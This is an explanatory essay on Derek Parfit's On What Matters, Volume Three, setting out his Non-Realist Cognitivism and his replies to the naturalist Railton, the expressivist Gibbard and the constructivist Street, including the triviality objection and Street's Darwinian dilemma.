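# Derek Parfit's On What Matters, Volume Three: the replies to Railton, Gibbard and Street

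## The book and Parfit's own view

*On What Matters* is a three-volume work of moral philosophy by Derek Parfit, a Senior Research Fellow at All Souls College, Oxford. Oxford University Press published the first two volumes in 2011. Parfit died on 1 January 2017, and the third volume came out later that month. Most of Volume Three is metaethics, the study of what moral and other normative claims mean, whether they can be true, and how we could know them. Parfit defends the claim that some things matter objectively, meaning that everyone has reasons to care about them, whatever they happen to want. Such a reason, called a normative reason, is a fact that counts in favour of an act, a desire or a belief, unlike a motive, which only explains it. For example, thin ice on a lake is a reason to stay off it, even for a skater who doesn't know the ice is thin.

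The book began as a set of replies. In 2010 the philosopher Peter Singer taught a seminar on a draft of the first two volumes, and he later collected critical essays under the title *Does Anything Really Matter?*. According to Andrew Sepielli's review of that collection, Singer picked most of the contributors because Parfit had criticised their views at length. Parfit answered all of them, and he said that without their essays he would have written none of Volume Three. The two books appeared together. Part Seven of Volume Three deals with naturalists, above all Peter Railton, Part Eight mainly with the expressivist Allan Gibbard, and Part Nine with a mixed group that includes the constructivist Sharon Street. In Part Ten, Parfit leaves metaethics and tries to bring act consequentialism closer to common-sense morality. The volume also includes full replies by Railton and Gibbard, but none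 by Street.

### Railton, Gibbard and Street

Railton, of the University of Michigan, is a naturalist. He holds that normative properties are natural properties, which the sciences could in principle study. But he does not think that normative concepts can be defined in natural terms. Similarly, the everyday concept of water does not include the idea of hydrogen, even though water contains hydrogen.

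Gibbard, also of Michigan, is an expressivist who explains normative claims by the attitudes or plans they express. Sepielli quotes his slogan, "Thinking what I ought to do is thinking what to do." As a quasi-realist, Gibbard also keeps the ordinary talk of normative truth and tries to make sense of it in terms of those attitudes and plans.

Street, of New York University, is a constructivist. She holds that an agent's reasons are determined by what follows from that agent's own evaluative standpoint, so no one has reasons that their own values don't support. She is also known for an evolutionary argument against views like Parfit's.

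Parfit was a non-naturalist. He believed in irreducibly normative truths, truths about reasons or value that nobody can restate in scientific or psychological terms, and he denied that they are truths about the natural world. In Volume Two, he wrote that naturalism and non-cognitivism (the family to which expressivism belongs) were both "close to Nihilism".

### Disagreement and the wasted life

Parfit found disagreement on these questions hard to bear. He argued that if someone as able and well informed as you has thought about a question for as long as you have and reached the opposite answer, you have no neutral reason to assume that the mistake is theirs. In the preface to Volume Three he says that such disagreements leave him "deeply worried". Later in the book he adds that if he and those who share his view cannot resolve them, they may have strong reasons to doubt that they are the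 ones who are right.

He also thought that the answer mattered a great deal. Mark Schroeder, another contributor to Singer's collection, quotes a passage from Volume Two in which Parfit wrote that if normative truths turned out to be reducible, he and his predecessors Henry Sidgwick and W. D. Ross "would have wasted much of our lives". They would have spent years on questions about irreducible truths that did not exist.

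Larry Temkin opens Singer's collection by telling Parfit that his life has not been wasted. Parfit had treated his own kind of objectivity and something tantamount to nihilism as the only options. Temkin replies that there are many positions in between, since values might depend on minds, hold only for some groups, or be contingent, and still be much more robust than nothing. Times Higher Education's review of *On What Matters* was blunter and found something "touchingly juvenile" in the thought that a life's worth could depend on a position in moral metaphysics.

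Parfit did argue for his either/or. In *Responses* (2017), a set of replies to a different group of critics, he considers the view that what agony is like gives us no reason to want to avoid it. If that were so, he says, we could have no such reason to care about anything else: "if even agony doesn't matter, nothing matters." This is a serious objection to anyone who denies that we can have reasons for our desires. Whether it answers Temkin depends on whether a value that rests on facts about us can count as mattering, which is what he and Parfit disagree about. The claim is harder to believe as a verdict on Parfit's own life, because his work on personal identity and future generations has shaped the thinking of many philosophers who reject his metaethics.

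Temkin also advised Parfit to spend less effort on refuting his opponents and to ask how "the insights of the opposing positions might usefully support or illuminate each other". Parfit says in Volume Three that he tried to do this. He concedes that he had misunderstood Railton and Gibbard in Volume Two, and he reports that the three of them have now resolved their main metaethical disagreements. This mattered to Parfit because he took disagreement with able critics as a reason to doubt his own views. His stake in reaching agreement is also a reason to look closely at what they agreed about.

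### Non-Realist Cognitivism

Parfit locates his own view by answering a series of questions, which Jussi Suikkanen (2016) sets out in *Non-Realist Cognitivism, Truth and Objectivity* from a draft of Volume Three. Parfit thinks that people who make normative claims mean to state truths, which non-cognitivists deny; that some of these claims are true, which nihilists, or error theorists, deny; and that some of these truths are irreducibly normative, which naturalists deny. Unlike metaphysical non-naturalists, he thinks irreducibly normative truths have no ontological implications, that is, they don't require any extra entity or property to exist. He calls this view Non-Realist Cognitivism. It holds that normative claims can be true without any part of reality making them true. The label is unfortunate, since it suggests to most readers that nothing really matters.

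When Parfit claims that suffering matters, he means that we have decisive reasons to care about it, and the notion of a reason makes this claim normative. He does not mean that people do care about suffering, which a psychologist could check with a survey. Laws and customs fully account for the claims that stealing is illegal and that eating with your mouth open is rude. As Farbod Akhlaghi explains in *Non-Realist Cognitivism, Truthmaking, and Ontological Cheating* (2022), Parfit calls such claims normative only in a "rule-implying" sense and treats them as ordinary empirical matters. Claims about reasons are normative in a "reason-implying" sense, and Parfit thinks the notion of a reason cannot be analysed in other terms. Saying that a reason "counts in favour" of something only restates the same idea.

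When Parfit calls such a claim true, he also means that anyone who denies it is mistaken. In one of his examples, two England supporters agree that something good happened today, because England beat Spain. One of them may say "That's true", yet neither need think a Spaniard mistaken for calling the result bad. But when people hear that rescuers have saved several survivors of a shipwreck, they call this good news and think that anyone who denied it would be mistaken. Parfit takes "suffering matters" to be true in this stronger sense.

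Parfit disagrees with other non-naturalists about what makes normative claims true. David Enoch, for instance, accepts that normative facts are a further part of reality and grants that his view loses some "plausibility points" as a result. Parfit thinks normative claims can be true without any such further part of reality. If there is any dependence, he says, reality has to conform to the truth. He compares normative truths to those of arithmetic. Two and two make four, and even an omnipotent God could not have made it otherwise. We do not learn this by experiment, and numbers have no causal effects, but hardly anyone hesitates to call it true. In *Responses*, Parfit remarks that mathematicians need not worry that all of arithmetic might be false because there are no numbers.

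Parfit also uses the comparison to explain how we could know about reasons. Richard Yetter Chappell's *Parfit's Ethics* (2021) explains that, for Parfit, we need causal contact with the world only to detect truths that could have been otherwise, whereas fully understanding a necessary truth can be enough to justify believing it. On this account, someone who has the concepts of pain and badness needs only to think clearly to see that pain is bad. People still make mistakes, because what seems self-evident to them may be false.

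### Two senses of "property"

If suffering matters, then presumably it has the property of mattering, and a critic will ask what sort of property that is. Parfit replies by distinguishing two senses of "property". In the necessarily co-extensive sense, two descriptions pick out the same property when they apply to exactly the same things in every possible case. Being triangular and being trilateral are then one property, because a closed straight-sided figure with three angles must have three sides, and vice versa. In the description-fitting sense, properties are as fine-grained as the descriptions themselves. Having three angles and having three sides are then different properties, since the first concerns corners and the second concerns edges. Parfit's own example in *Responses* is that being the only even prime number and being the positive square root of 4 are different properties in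 this sense, though both are true only of the number 2.

Parfit uses this distinction to answer naturalists. Suppose that in every possible case an act is right exactly when it minimises suffering. A naturalist will say that rightness is the minimising of suffering. Parfit can accept that in the co-extensive sense but insist that in the finer, description-fitting sense rightness is a different, non-natural property. He thinks accepting this extra property commits him to nothing further, because when we talk about description-fitting properties we only restate what we were already saying. For example, "the Sun has the property of being hot" adds nothing to "the Sun is hot".

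That last step is too quick. The longer sentence about the Sun does restate the plain one, but the plain one is a claim about a very large hot object. Restating a sentence in terms of properties preserves whatever commitments it had, so it can't show that "suffering matters" has none. Parfit comes close to granting this when he discusses David Copp, a naturalist who rejects the fine-grained sense of "property". He says there that the only important question is whether there are non-natural normative *facts*. Copp accepts such facts so long as a "fact" is just a true proposition, and on that basis Parfit declares their main metaethical disagreement over. Accepting non-natural facts in this sense commits us to very little about the world, perhaps so little that it is unclear what naturalists were supposed to be denying.

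### Can a truth weigh nothing?

Parfit never explains what it would be for a truth to carry ontological weight. He says he uses the phrase to describe views he doesn't accept. Instead, he offers two ways to use the word "reality". We can use it narrowly, for what exists in the weighty sense, and then some truths are not made true by any part of reality. Or we can use it so widely that every truth is about reality, and then reality includes more than the natural world, though the additions are harmless. Neither use shows that normative truths are among the harmless ones, which is what a doubter wants to be shown.

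The comparison with mathematics was supposed to help here, but philosophers disagree about numbers much as they disagree about values. Platonists say that numbers exist outside space and time, nominalists say that there are none, and Parfit says that the question is too unclear to have an answer. Suikkanen points to a tension in Parfit's position. Parfit rejects metaphysical non-naturalism partly because an extra normative layer of reality would clash with a scientific world view. Yet mathematical truths seem to be about numbers, and a naturalist could object to numbers on the same ground. The comparison works only if we can settle which mathematical claims are true without settling whether numbers exist.

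Chappell suggests the more modest conclusion that it is unclear how much, if at all, positing abstract objects counts against a theory. That seems about right. It still helps Parfit, since a critic who does arithmetic without qualms can't dismiss objective values merely for being abstract. But people who disagree about a sum can usually settle the matter, and this difference from ethics ought to have bothered Parfit, given his worry about disagreement. At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he had written of ethics that "We cannot yet predict whether, as in Mathematics, we will all reach agreement", a line quoted in Schroeder's review of *On What Matters, Volumes 1 and 2*.

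Suikkanen's main objection concerns what the truth of "suffering matters" consists in, if nothing in reality makes it true. Parfit rules out correspondence to some part of reality. Deflationists hold that "it is true that suffering matters" means no more than "suffering matters", but Suikkanen argues that this view would leave Parfit without a position of his own. If he treats talk of facts in the same thin way, he has to grant that it is a fact that suffering matters, and he can no longer say what metaphysical non-naturalists assert and he denies. If he keeps a thicker notion of fact and says that there are no normative facts, he agrees on every point with those error theorists who advise us to keep our normative beliefs anyway. Theories that tie truth to coherence or usefulness would make it contingent whether agony gives us reasons, and Parfit thought it a necessary truth that it does.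 Suikkanen also rejects accounts based on idealised justification, which leaves the view that truth is primitive. Parfit might have been content with that, since he already held that the concept of a reason resists explanation. But his account of what it is for suffering to matter would then rest on two unexplained notions and an assurance that neither requires anything to exist.

Akhlaghi thinks that many philosophers privately suspect Parfit of cheating ontologically, which he defines as accepting a claim as true while refusing to accept whatever would have to exist to make it true. For example, a rose's being red makes it true that the rose is red, and the explanation does not run the other way. Some theorists hold that every truth needs a truthmaker, while others allow exceptions, possibly including necessary truths. On Akhlaghi's first reading, Parfit claims this exception for the pure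 truths of logic, mathematics and normativity. Because they are necessary, nothing has to make them true, and to say that normative properties exist "non-ontologically" is only to say that some of these truths are about them. This reading is tidy, but it still needs an explanation of why necessary truths would not need truthmakers.

Akhlaghi's second reading draws on the Austrian philosopher Alexius Meinong, who held that we can refer to objects that do not exist and say true things about them. On this reading, normative properties do not exist, yet "suffering matters" is about one of them and is true. This fits Parfit's wide use of "reality", but it commits him to a doctrine that most philosophers find hard to accept.

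Others have since tried to strengthen the view. Jack and Khuramy (2025), in *The semantic challenge to non-realist cognitivism overcome*, combine the two ideas in a Meinongian account of reference built on truthmaker theory. They aim to answer the charge that Non-Realist Cognitivists have nothing non-trivial to say about what moral claims mean and when they are true. *Avoiding Moral Commitment*, a paper for the *Journal of the American Philosophical Association*, offers a simpler defence of "relaxed realists", including Parfit. It argues that if moral properties explain nothing, as relaxed realists say, then moral truths do not require them on any of the usual tests of ontological commitment. This would give Parfit moral truths without ontological commitment to moral properties, and without a special sense of "exist". But the defence depends entirely on the claim that moral properties explain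 nothing, and if they explain nothing, they do not help to explain why anyone believes in them.

Parfit endorsed none of these repairs, and Akhlaghi complains that Parfit sought agreement before making his view clear enough for anyone to agree with. Akhlaghi calls trying to follow Temkin's advice in every case the greatest mistake of Volume Three. Neither Railton nor Gibbard appeals to truths without truthmakers or to non-existent objects, so a reader cannot tell from their friendly replies which version of Parfit's view, if any, they were accepting. The complaint can be pushed too far, because people often agree on a claim before any of them has a theory of it. But Parfit, Railton and Gibbard had agreed all along that suffering matters, and their disagreement was about the theory of that claim.

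## Railton and Gibbard: the disagreements Parfit thought resolved

### The mountain

In Volume One, Parfit considers three kinds of moral theorist. Kantians, in his revised version of their theory, ask which principles everyone could rationally will everyone to accept. Contractualists ask which principles nobody could reasonably reject, and rule consequentialists ask which principles would make things go best. Parfit adjusted each of these theories, which most philosophers treat as rivals, until all three picked out the same principles. He concluded that their defenders were climbing one mountain from different sides, the image behind the manuscript's first title, *Climbing the Mountain*.

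Gibbard retells one of Parfit's examples in a 2012 review of the first two volumes for the London Review of Books. Five girls are on one rock in the sea and a sixth is alone on another, and a rescuer has time to reach only one rock. Each girl could rationally will her own rescue. Parfit thinks the sixth could also rationally will the rescue of the five, even though she would die, but that she isn't rationally required to. It would be crazy, however, for one of the five to will that all five die to save the sixth. Saving the five is therefore the only outcome all six could rationally will, so the Kantian test gives the same answer as consequentialism.

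Gibbard thought the general argument succeeded "beautifully", though he admitted that he might be easily persuaded. Barbara Herman, one of the book's commentators, complained of a "mismatch of methods", and Parfit agreed that he had not built on the ideas Kant himself thought fundamental. Jonathan Dancy, in a memoir of Parfit for the British Academy, says the mountain needs a fourth side for W. D. Ross, who believed in several basic duties that can conflict. So the theories Parfit reconciled are his own versions of them. Unlike Kant, Railton and Gibbard were able to object to Parfit's versions of their views.

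Parfit had not extended this image to metaethicists in Volume Two. He suspected that some of them, perhaps including Bernard Williams, lacked the concept of a normative reason and so were not discussing his subject. Railton extended the image in "Two Sides of the Meta-Ethical Mountain?", an essay for Singer's collection. In a 2020 interview for the Future of Life Institute, *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems*, he recalled suggesting to Parfit that a naturalist and a non-naturalist were also climbing towards the same summit, and that as their views developed they would find they weren't really disagreeing. Railton said that Parfit "accepted that picture".

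### The Triviality Objection

Railton and Parfit started far apart. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Railton argued that moral properties depend on natural properties and may reduce to them, and that moral inquiry is continuous with empirical inquiry. Parfit's main argument against this kind of view is the Triviality Objection. Suppose a naturalist claims that being right is the same as minimizing suffering. This seems to give us important information about which acts are right. But if rightness is the minimizing of suffering, Parfit says, the claim only relates a property to itself. It gives us the negative information that there is no separate property of rightness, but none of the positive information it seemed to give. Parfit came to regret the objection's name, because he thought the absence of irreducibly normative truths would not be trivial.

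Naturalists will point out that when physicists discovered that heat is molecular kinetic energy, they also claimed that one property is the same as another, and nobody calls that claim empty. Parfit agrees that it isn't empty, because he thinks the ordinary concept of heat contains a gap "waiting to be filled". It is the concept of the property, whatever it is, that melts solids, turns liquids into gases and causes certain sensations, and physicists found out which property does all this. Parfit thinks the concept of rightness has no such gap. We can speak of the property, whatever it is, that makes acts right, and minimizing suffering may turn out to be that property. But the property that *makes* acts right is different from their being right, much as the blow that breaks a window is different from the window's being broken.

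Railton thinks the two cases are closer than that. In his essay, as Sepielli reports, he treats a concept as setting a "job description" that some property may turn out to fill. The job description for "most reason to do" includes a privileged role in deliberation about how to act and some paradigm cases that any candidate has to fit. A naturalist who identifies rightness with minimizing suffering is then claiming that this property fills the job description and that others, such as maximizing wealth, do not. That claim gives positive information, which people can dispute. Frank Jackson makes a similar reply, in which the commitments of ordinary morality set the job description.

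Railton's reply seems to defeat the charge of triviality. A claim can be informative because it connects two ways of thinking about one thing, and Parfit needs a reason why no moral claim could be informative in this way. His further argument, the Normativity Objection, is that normative properties could no more be natural than rivers could be sonnets. Bedke (2020), in *What Normativity Cannot Be*, grants that some identities are absurd on their face, such as justice being the number 4. But he points out that a gap between normative and natural concepts shows only that the concepts don't establish an identity, not that they rule one out.

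Sepielli thinks philosophers generally reject Parfit's argument, and he rejects it too. But he regrets that none of Singer's contributors tried to make the argument attractive, and he sketches how someone might. Suppose you fear that the world contains no value. If a naturalist tells you that something already in the world satisfies the concept of value, they have added nothing to the world you feared, so you may well still be afraid. This probably captures what moved Parfit, but it is an awkward defence for him because he denied that his own normative truths add anything to the world.

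### The settlement with Railton

Parfit called his non-natural properties "non-ontological", so Railton asked why Parfit would not be satisfied with properties understood as "mere shadows of predicates", which a naturalist can readily accept. Parfit nearly was, and he invited Railton to adopt a "wider" naturalism that would recognise rightness as a separate property in the description-fitting sense.

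In his reply, Railton accepts Parfit's talk of extra "properties" so long as nobody treats them as further things that exist. He says he uses "job descriptions" in much the way Parfit uses description-fitting properties, to draw distinctions and convey information. Where Parfit would say that rightness and the minimizing of suffering might be two properties that always occur together, Railton prefers to say that two concepts present one property in different ways. He thinks they differ here only in their preferred wording.

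They also agreed about the example that mattered most to Parfit. In the 2020 interview Railton says that he and Parfit would both explain why pain is bad by pointing to what it is like. If those natural features were not enough to make pain bad, he says, there would be no value ingredient that anyone could "sprinkle" on it to make it bad. He compares the concept of an organism. Biologists can't translate it into particle physics, partly because living things might consist of silicon as well as carbon, yet they no longer think that matter needs a vital spirit to be alive. Normative concepts may likewise be untranslatable into natural terms even though natural conditions satisfy them. Railton says that Parfit worked on distinguishing the concepts, while he himself works on what satisfies them.

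Railton's account of what Parfit meant is less settled than it first sounds. Railton says that by the irreducibility of the normative, Parfit "really means, should mean, and I think agrees that he means" an irreducibility of concepts. "Should mean" is a recommendation, and Parfit, who had died three years earlier, could not confirm whether he had accepted it.

Railton thought the remaining disagreement was about knowledge. Parfit thought that people can know basic moral truths a priori, by thought alone. Railton thinks of moral intuition as more like a native speaker's feel for grammar, a complex body of learned knowledge that nobody has organised into simple principles. He rightly stresses that this disagreement isn't metaphysical, but it affects the argument about heat. Nobody could have worked out from the concept of heat alone that heat is molecular energy. If Parfit is right that careful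 thought is enough in ethics, then finding out what is right is very unlike finding out what heat is, and Railton's analogy is much weaker. Railton's view, if correct, threatens Parfit's favourite comparison, between ethics and arithmetic. They agreed on how to use the word "property" but still disagreed about whether ethics is more like physics or mathematics.

Railton and Parfit may also have had a deeper disagreement about reasons. In 1986 Railton held that a rational agent may have no reason to obey moral demands, even though those demands apply to them. Parfit held that everyone has reasons to care about suffering, whatever they want. Agreeing on how to count properties does not resolve this disagreement.

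### Thinking what to do

Gibbard begins from deliberation. In the abstract of one of his papers, he imagines telling you that he has figured out what he ought to do and has also figured out what to do. He says you would need some ingenuity to find two separate announcements there. He means the "ought" that takes everything into account, not a specifically moral one. For this "ought", he thinks, the question of what I ought to do is the same as the question of what to do, which is the point of his slogan. On his view, a person who concludes that they ought to leave now has decided in favour of leaving rather than detected a special fact about it.

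Parfit objected that this removes the difference between judging and acting. People often stay in bed while thinking they ought to get up. Sepielli describes two replies from Gibbard. One is that a normative judgement leads to action only in a coherent agent, whose "normative control system" governs their motives. In a weak-willed person, the system produces the judgement, but some other motive determines what they do. Gibbard can therefore say that the person in bed sincerely thinks they ought to get up.

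Gibbard's other reply relies on the idea of disagreement in plan. Suppose Ann goes home by train and Ben drives. They have not disagreed about anything. But if Ann thinks that the thing to do in Ben's exact circumstances is to take the train, she and Ben disagree about what to do in those circumstances, although only Ben will ever be in them. This lets Gibbard treat two normative judgements as conflicting without first supposing a normative fact that one of them gets wrong.

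A thought experiment in Clarke-Doane's *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026) helps show why someone might include plans in an account of normative judgment. Clarke-Doane imagines two communities with different normative words, one that applies to killing one person to save five and another that applies to sparing the one and letting the five die. Both communities know everything about both properties, but they still differ over whether to kill the one. Clarke-Doane says that, for practical purposes, they might as well disagree about whether they ought to. This is uncomfortable for Parfit, because properties in his fine-grained sense are so abundant that each community can have its own. He could insist that only one of the words expresses what we have most reason to do, but each community will say that about its own word. They still have to decide what to do once they know which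 act has which property, and Gibbard's theory is about that decision.

### The settlement with Gibbard

In his 2012 review for the London Review of Books, Gibbard found Parfit convincing "in almost every respect" but found the position Parfit reached "impossible to believe". He could not see what it would be for a brain to respond, non-causally, to non-natural facts. If there are no non-natural properties, he wrote, we should conclude that things still matter and that Parfit is wrong about what mattering is.

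By Volume Three, Gibbard says he is "happy with talk of what's 'non-natural'", on one reading of it. He now takes Parfit to deny that any non-natural realm helps to explain things, and to use the word more modestly, to indicate true thoughts. Parfit then says that they have resolved their two deepest disagreements: "Each of us now accepts some version of the other's main claim." Gibbard accepts that there are some irreducibly normative truths, and Parfit accepts that Gibbard's method can at least partly explain much of our normative thinking. Gibbard calls this method oblique because an expressivist describes the state of mind of someone who thinks they ought to do something, rather than defining "ought".

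Gibbard conceded less than this suggests. In *Concepts of Concepts as Normative*, Gibbard (2009) had already said that, like a non-naturalist, he gives no straight definitions of normative terms in naturalistic terms. In Volume Three, he complains that Parfit's explanation of the description-fitting sense of "property" leaves Parfit's meaning unclear to him, since it doesn't settle when two such properties are the same. His best guess is that Parfit uses "property" for what Gibbard calls the "concept of a property", and "fact" for what Gibbard calls a "true thought". On that translation, Gibbard has agreed that some true thoughts involve normative concepts and that these differ from the concepts of science, both of which he could have accepted in 2009.

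Parfit wanted something stronger, and he proposed a view he called Expressivist Cognitivism. On this view, when you say that some fact is a reason to act, you issue an imperative, "Weigh this fact in favour of this act!", and also claim that you are getting it right in issuing it. The imperative comes from Gibbard, and Parfit added the claim because he thought a pure expressivist leaves it out.

Gibbard writes that some moral truths, such as that it's wrong to torture people for fun, are so clear that stating them is pointless. That does not sound like someone reporting a mere preference. As a quasi-realist, he can say that he is getting it right about torture and that anyone who disagrees is mistaken. But he can then explain this claim as he explains his other moral claims, by the attitude or plan it expresses. Parfit needs "getting it right" to mean grasping a truth that isn't reducible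 to anyone's attitudes. Both men could therefore accept Expressivist Cognitivism word for word and still disagree about its second half, so it doesn't seem to be a view they shared. Parfit also presents it partly as a way for Gibbard to improve his theory.

### How much did they agree about?

Parfit called the combination of the three positions "Another Triple Theory", after the Triple Theory in Volume One. According to the book description on Schweitzer Online, this "happy convergence" supports the view that the theories are true. In *Parfit, Derek. On What Matters. Vol. 3*, a review for *Ethics*, Laskowski (2018) doubts that there was much convergence to explain.

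Laskowski argues that the agreement is about words and concepts. Naturalists and non-naturalists have traditionally disagreed about the metaphysical claim that normative properties are identical to natural ones. Railton went on accepting that claim, but added a use of the word "property" that both he and Parfit explain by reference to descriptions, and that is used in an account of meaning. Gibbard said almost outright that he understood the word this way. Laskowski doesn't deny that they agreed about something, but he thinks Parfit played down how linguistic the agreement was.

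Laskowski also thinks Parfit missed a chance to reach a further agreement with Railton. Both say that natural features suffice for normative ones. They could have gone on to ask whether this connection is itself natural or irreducibly normative, and a shared answer would have been an agreement about the world. On Gibbard, Laskowski observes that hybridism, the view that normative claims combine a belief with an attitude, has a long history. If Parfit and Gibbard did converge, it may have been on hybridism rather than on Non-Realist Cognitivism, which Parfit said few theorists had even considered.

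Laskowski offers a different reading, in which Parfit is recommending a concept. Parfit calls it a "difficult, partly empirical question" whether most people have beliefs that involve the concept of a purely normative reason, and he spends much of the book on what his critics *could* accept. He also says that such beliefs may lead people to try harder to prevent suffering, for instance by giving to aid agencies. If people would do more good with his concept of a reason than without it, that would explain why he wrote with such urgency. This reading is appealing, but recommending a concept can't have been Parfit's only aim. He wanted there to be truths about reasons, and a concept may be useful even if nothing falls under it. Gibbard warns against this mistake of treating reasons for *wanting* to believe that normative inquiry isn't hopeless as reasons for believing it.

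A more damaging possibility is that the settlement leaves Parfit holding his opponents' view. In discussing both Gibbard and Copp, he allows a sense of "fact" that means only the content of a true thought. If non-natural facts are only that, the difference between the natural and the normative lies in how we think about things, and the things themselves may be just as a naturalist describes them. Bedke reads the exchange with Railton this way. He suggests that Parfit seems willing to grant that normative properties in the robust sense can be identical to natural ones, and to insist only on a difference between properties in a minimal sense. Bedke finds that difference much less interesting, because asserting it comes so close to saying that normative concepts aren't natural concepts, which hardly anyone disputes.

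Even complete agreement with Railton and Gibbard would have done little to ease Parfit's worry about disagreement with able critics, since he had many others, including Jackson, Simon Blackburn, Street and philosophers outside Singer's collection. The agreement he did reach is also not very good evidence, because the three men didn't reach it separately. They read each other's replies and adjusted what they took "property" to mean. The exception is their shared view that normative concepts resist definition in natural terms, which is some evidence because each of them reached it from his own direction.

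Parfit could give a good answer to the objection that all this is only about concepts. Two mathematicians can agree that there is no largest prime number even if only one of them believes that numbers exist, and Parfit thought of reasons in the same way. He had feared naturalism because it claimed that science could in principle state every truth, and Railton and Gibbard both now said that some truths can't be restated in scientific terms. A critic who demands further agreement about what in the world these truths consist in is asking Parfit to settle a question that he thought too unclear to have an answer.

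This works fairly well for Railton but less well for Gibbard, since Gibbard and Parfit still seem to differ over what it is to get such a truth right. It also has a drawback in both cases, because neither man's theory had ever defined normative concepts in natural terms. If that is enough to keep a theory from being "close to Nihilism", then neither theory was close to it when Parfit wrote those words in Volume Two.

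## Street: evolved beliefs and reasons that depend on the agent

Street thinks that nothing has value independently of our evaluative attitudes, which include desires and feelings of approval as well as judgements about reasons. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), she defines a realist about value as someone who thinks that at least some evaluative truths hold independently of all these attitudes. Parfit is a realist by this definition, because he thinks we would have reasons to avoid agony even if we didn't care about it. Street's best-known argument against realism, an evolutionary debunking argument, is that if realism were true, our value beliefs would be unjustified, because natural selection shaped them without regard to their truth. She thinks this is a good reason to reject realism, and doesn't conclude that our value beliefs are unjustified.

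### The Darwinian dilemma

Street's premise is that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. A creature that treated danger to its life as a reason to go ahead would leave few descendants. People nearly everywhere value their own survival, put their children before strangers and return favours, though we can imagine people who punish kindness and neglect their children on principle.

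Street thinks that people inherit basic tendencies, like the pull a bird may feel towards feeding its young, rather than finished moral judgements. Natural selection acted on these tendencies, which influenced the judgements that people later learned to put into words and to question. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might have felt that killing another man's offspring was sometimes called for, and people's considered moral views would have been different too. Street admits that the evolutionary details are speculative and makes her argument conditional on the outline being correct.

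A realist has to say how this influence is related to the independent truths about value. If there is no relation, relying on evolved values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer. You might land there, but only by luck, so most of our value beliefs would probably be false. A realist may reply that people have long thought critically about their values. Street answers that we can test a value judgement only against other value judgements, which selection also influenced.

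If there is instead a relation, the obvious explanation is that our ancestors survived partly because they could recognise what they had reason to do. Parfit once suggested something like this, comparing our ability to respond to reasons with a cheetah's speed. Street calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis with a better rival. On her "adaptive link" account, judging that you should help those who have helped you was useful, whether or not it was true, because it got people to return favours, much as a reflex gets you to pull your hand off a hot surface. This account is simpler, because it mentions no evaluative truths. It is also clearer, since everyone can see how failing to notice a predator gets an animal killed, but nobody has explained how failing to notice an irreducibly normative truth would. And it explains why we tend to make some judgements that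 many people now reject, such as that our own group matters more than outsiders. The tracking account can't explain these by saying that our ancestors recognised their truth.

Artiga (2015) argues in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* that the three main objections to a tracking relation all fail. But Parfit could hardly rely on tracking in Street's sense, because he holds that normative truths have no causal effects and so can't have helped anyone to survive.

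Selim Berker sets out another option for realists in a seminar handout, *Applications in Metaethics* (2013). Selection might have pushed our beliefs towards the truth, but not *because* they were true. For instance, pain usually accompanies injury, so animals that avoided pain did better. If what pain is like also makes it bad, then selection led us to a true belief about pain, even though the belief's truth didn't cause us to hold it. Robert Nozick gave this kind of explanation for ethical behaviour in 1981. The pain explanation works only for someone who already believes that what pain is like makes it bad, and Street will ask where that belief came from.

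Berker also points out that even if the dilemma succeeds, it shows only that either realism is false or we know very little about value. To conclude that realism is false, Street has to add that such widespread ignorance is too implausible to accept, and Parfit would readily agree that it is.

### Parfit's replies

One of Parfit's replies is that the argument undermines the beliefs it relies on. To accept it, we must think that the evidence for evolution gives us a reason to believe in evolution. That belief is also normative, and the brains that form it have the same evolutionary history. Another seminar handout, *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), describes a common version of this response, on which it is "crazy talk" to claim that what we have reason to believe depends on our attitudes. Street is willing to make that claim. In 2006 she already thought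 that her argument extended to reasons for belief, and *Street on evolution and the normativity of epistemic reasons* (2015) examines a later paper in which she argues against realism about these reasons. Parfit's reply therefore shows how much she has to give up, but not that her position is inconsistent.

Parfit also denied that evolution explains our most important normative beliefs, such as the belief that everyone's well-being matters equally. Someone who acted on this belief would give strangers resources that their rivals were giving their own children, so selection is unlikely to have favoured it. That is a fair point, but Street never claimed that selection produced each of our values directly. People may have started with an evolved sympathy for their relatives and reached impartial concern by finding no relevant difference between relatives and strangers. Street also says that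 her dilemma is "not distinctly Darwinian". Any good causal explanation of our values that leaves out independent truths raises the same problem, whether the explanation is biological or cultural.

### Could any cause pass Parfit's test?

Chappell, who shares Parfit's belief in objective, non-natural truths about value, makes a similar point in *Knowing What Matters* (2012), written for Singer's collection. He thinks Parfit conceded too much to the sceptic. In Volume Two, Parfit granted that if evolutionary forces had mostly produced our normative beliefs, this would count strongly against the view that we hold them because they are credible in themselves. He then argued for several pages that evolutionary forces had not produced them. Chappell finds this baffling because, if evolution didn't cause our beliefs, some other natural process did, and on Parfit's view no normative truth took part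 in that process either.

Parfit answers in Volume Three that we don't yet know enough about the other possible causes to assume that they are unrelated to the truth. His complaint about evolution is that it would have given us the same normative beliefs "whether or not they were true". Chappell replies that no belief could pass this test. If, impossibly, agony weren't bad but the natural world were just as it is, people would still believe that agony is bad, because badness causes nothing and its absence would change nothing in anyone's brain. They would believe it whether they got the belief from natural selection, their parents or years of philosophy. Chappell's objection seems decisive. Parfit's test would even rule out knowledge of arithmetic, since he thinks that numbers have no effects either.

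Parfit supports his complaint with an example in which you discover that you believe incest between siblings is wrong only because a hypnotist flipped a coin to decide what to make you believe. Parfit says that you could no longer justifiably assume that the belief is true. According to Chappell, you couldn't simply assume this before the discovery either. You have to examine the belief in light of everything else you think, and you may or may not find good grounds for it. Chappell accuses Parfit of the genetic fallacy, judging a belief by its origin.

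Chappell is too quick here, because if incest seemed wrong to you, that was some reason to think it wrong, and you lose this reason when you learn about the coin. But the example doesn't help Parfit much. The coin is disturbing because it could so easily have landed the other way, and natural selection may have been less likely to turn out differently. Chappell suggests that animals which gain from cooperating and from looking after their young are likely to come to value sympathy and friendship. If these are good, it is no coincidence that such animals think so.

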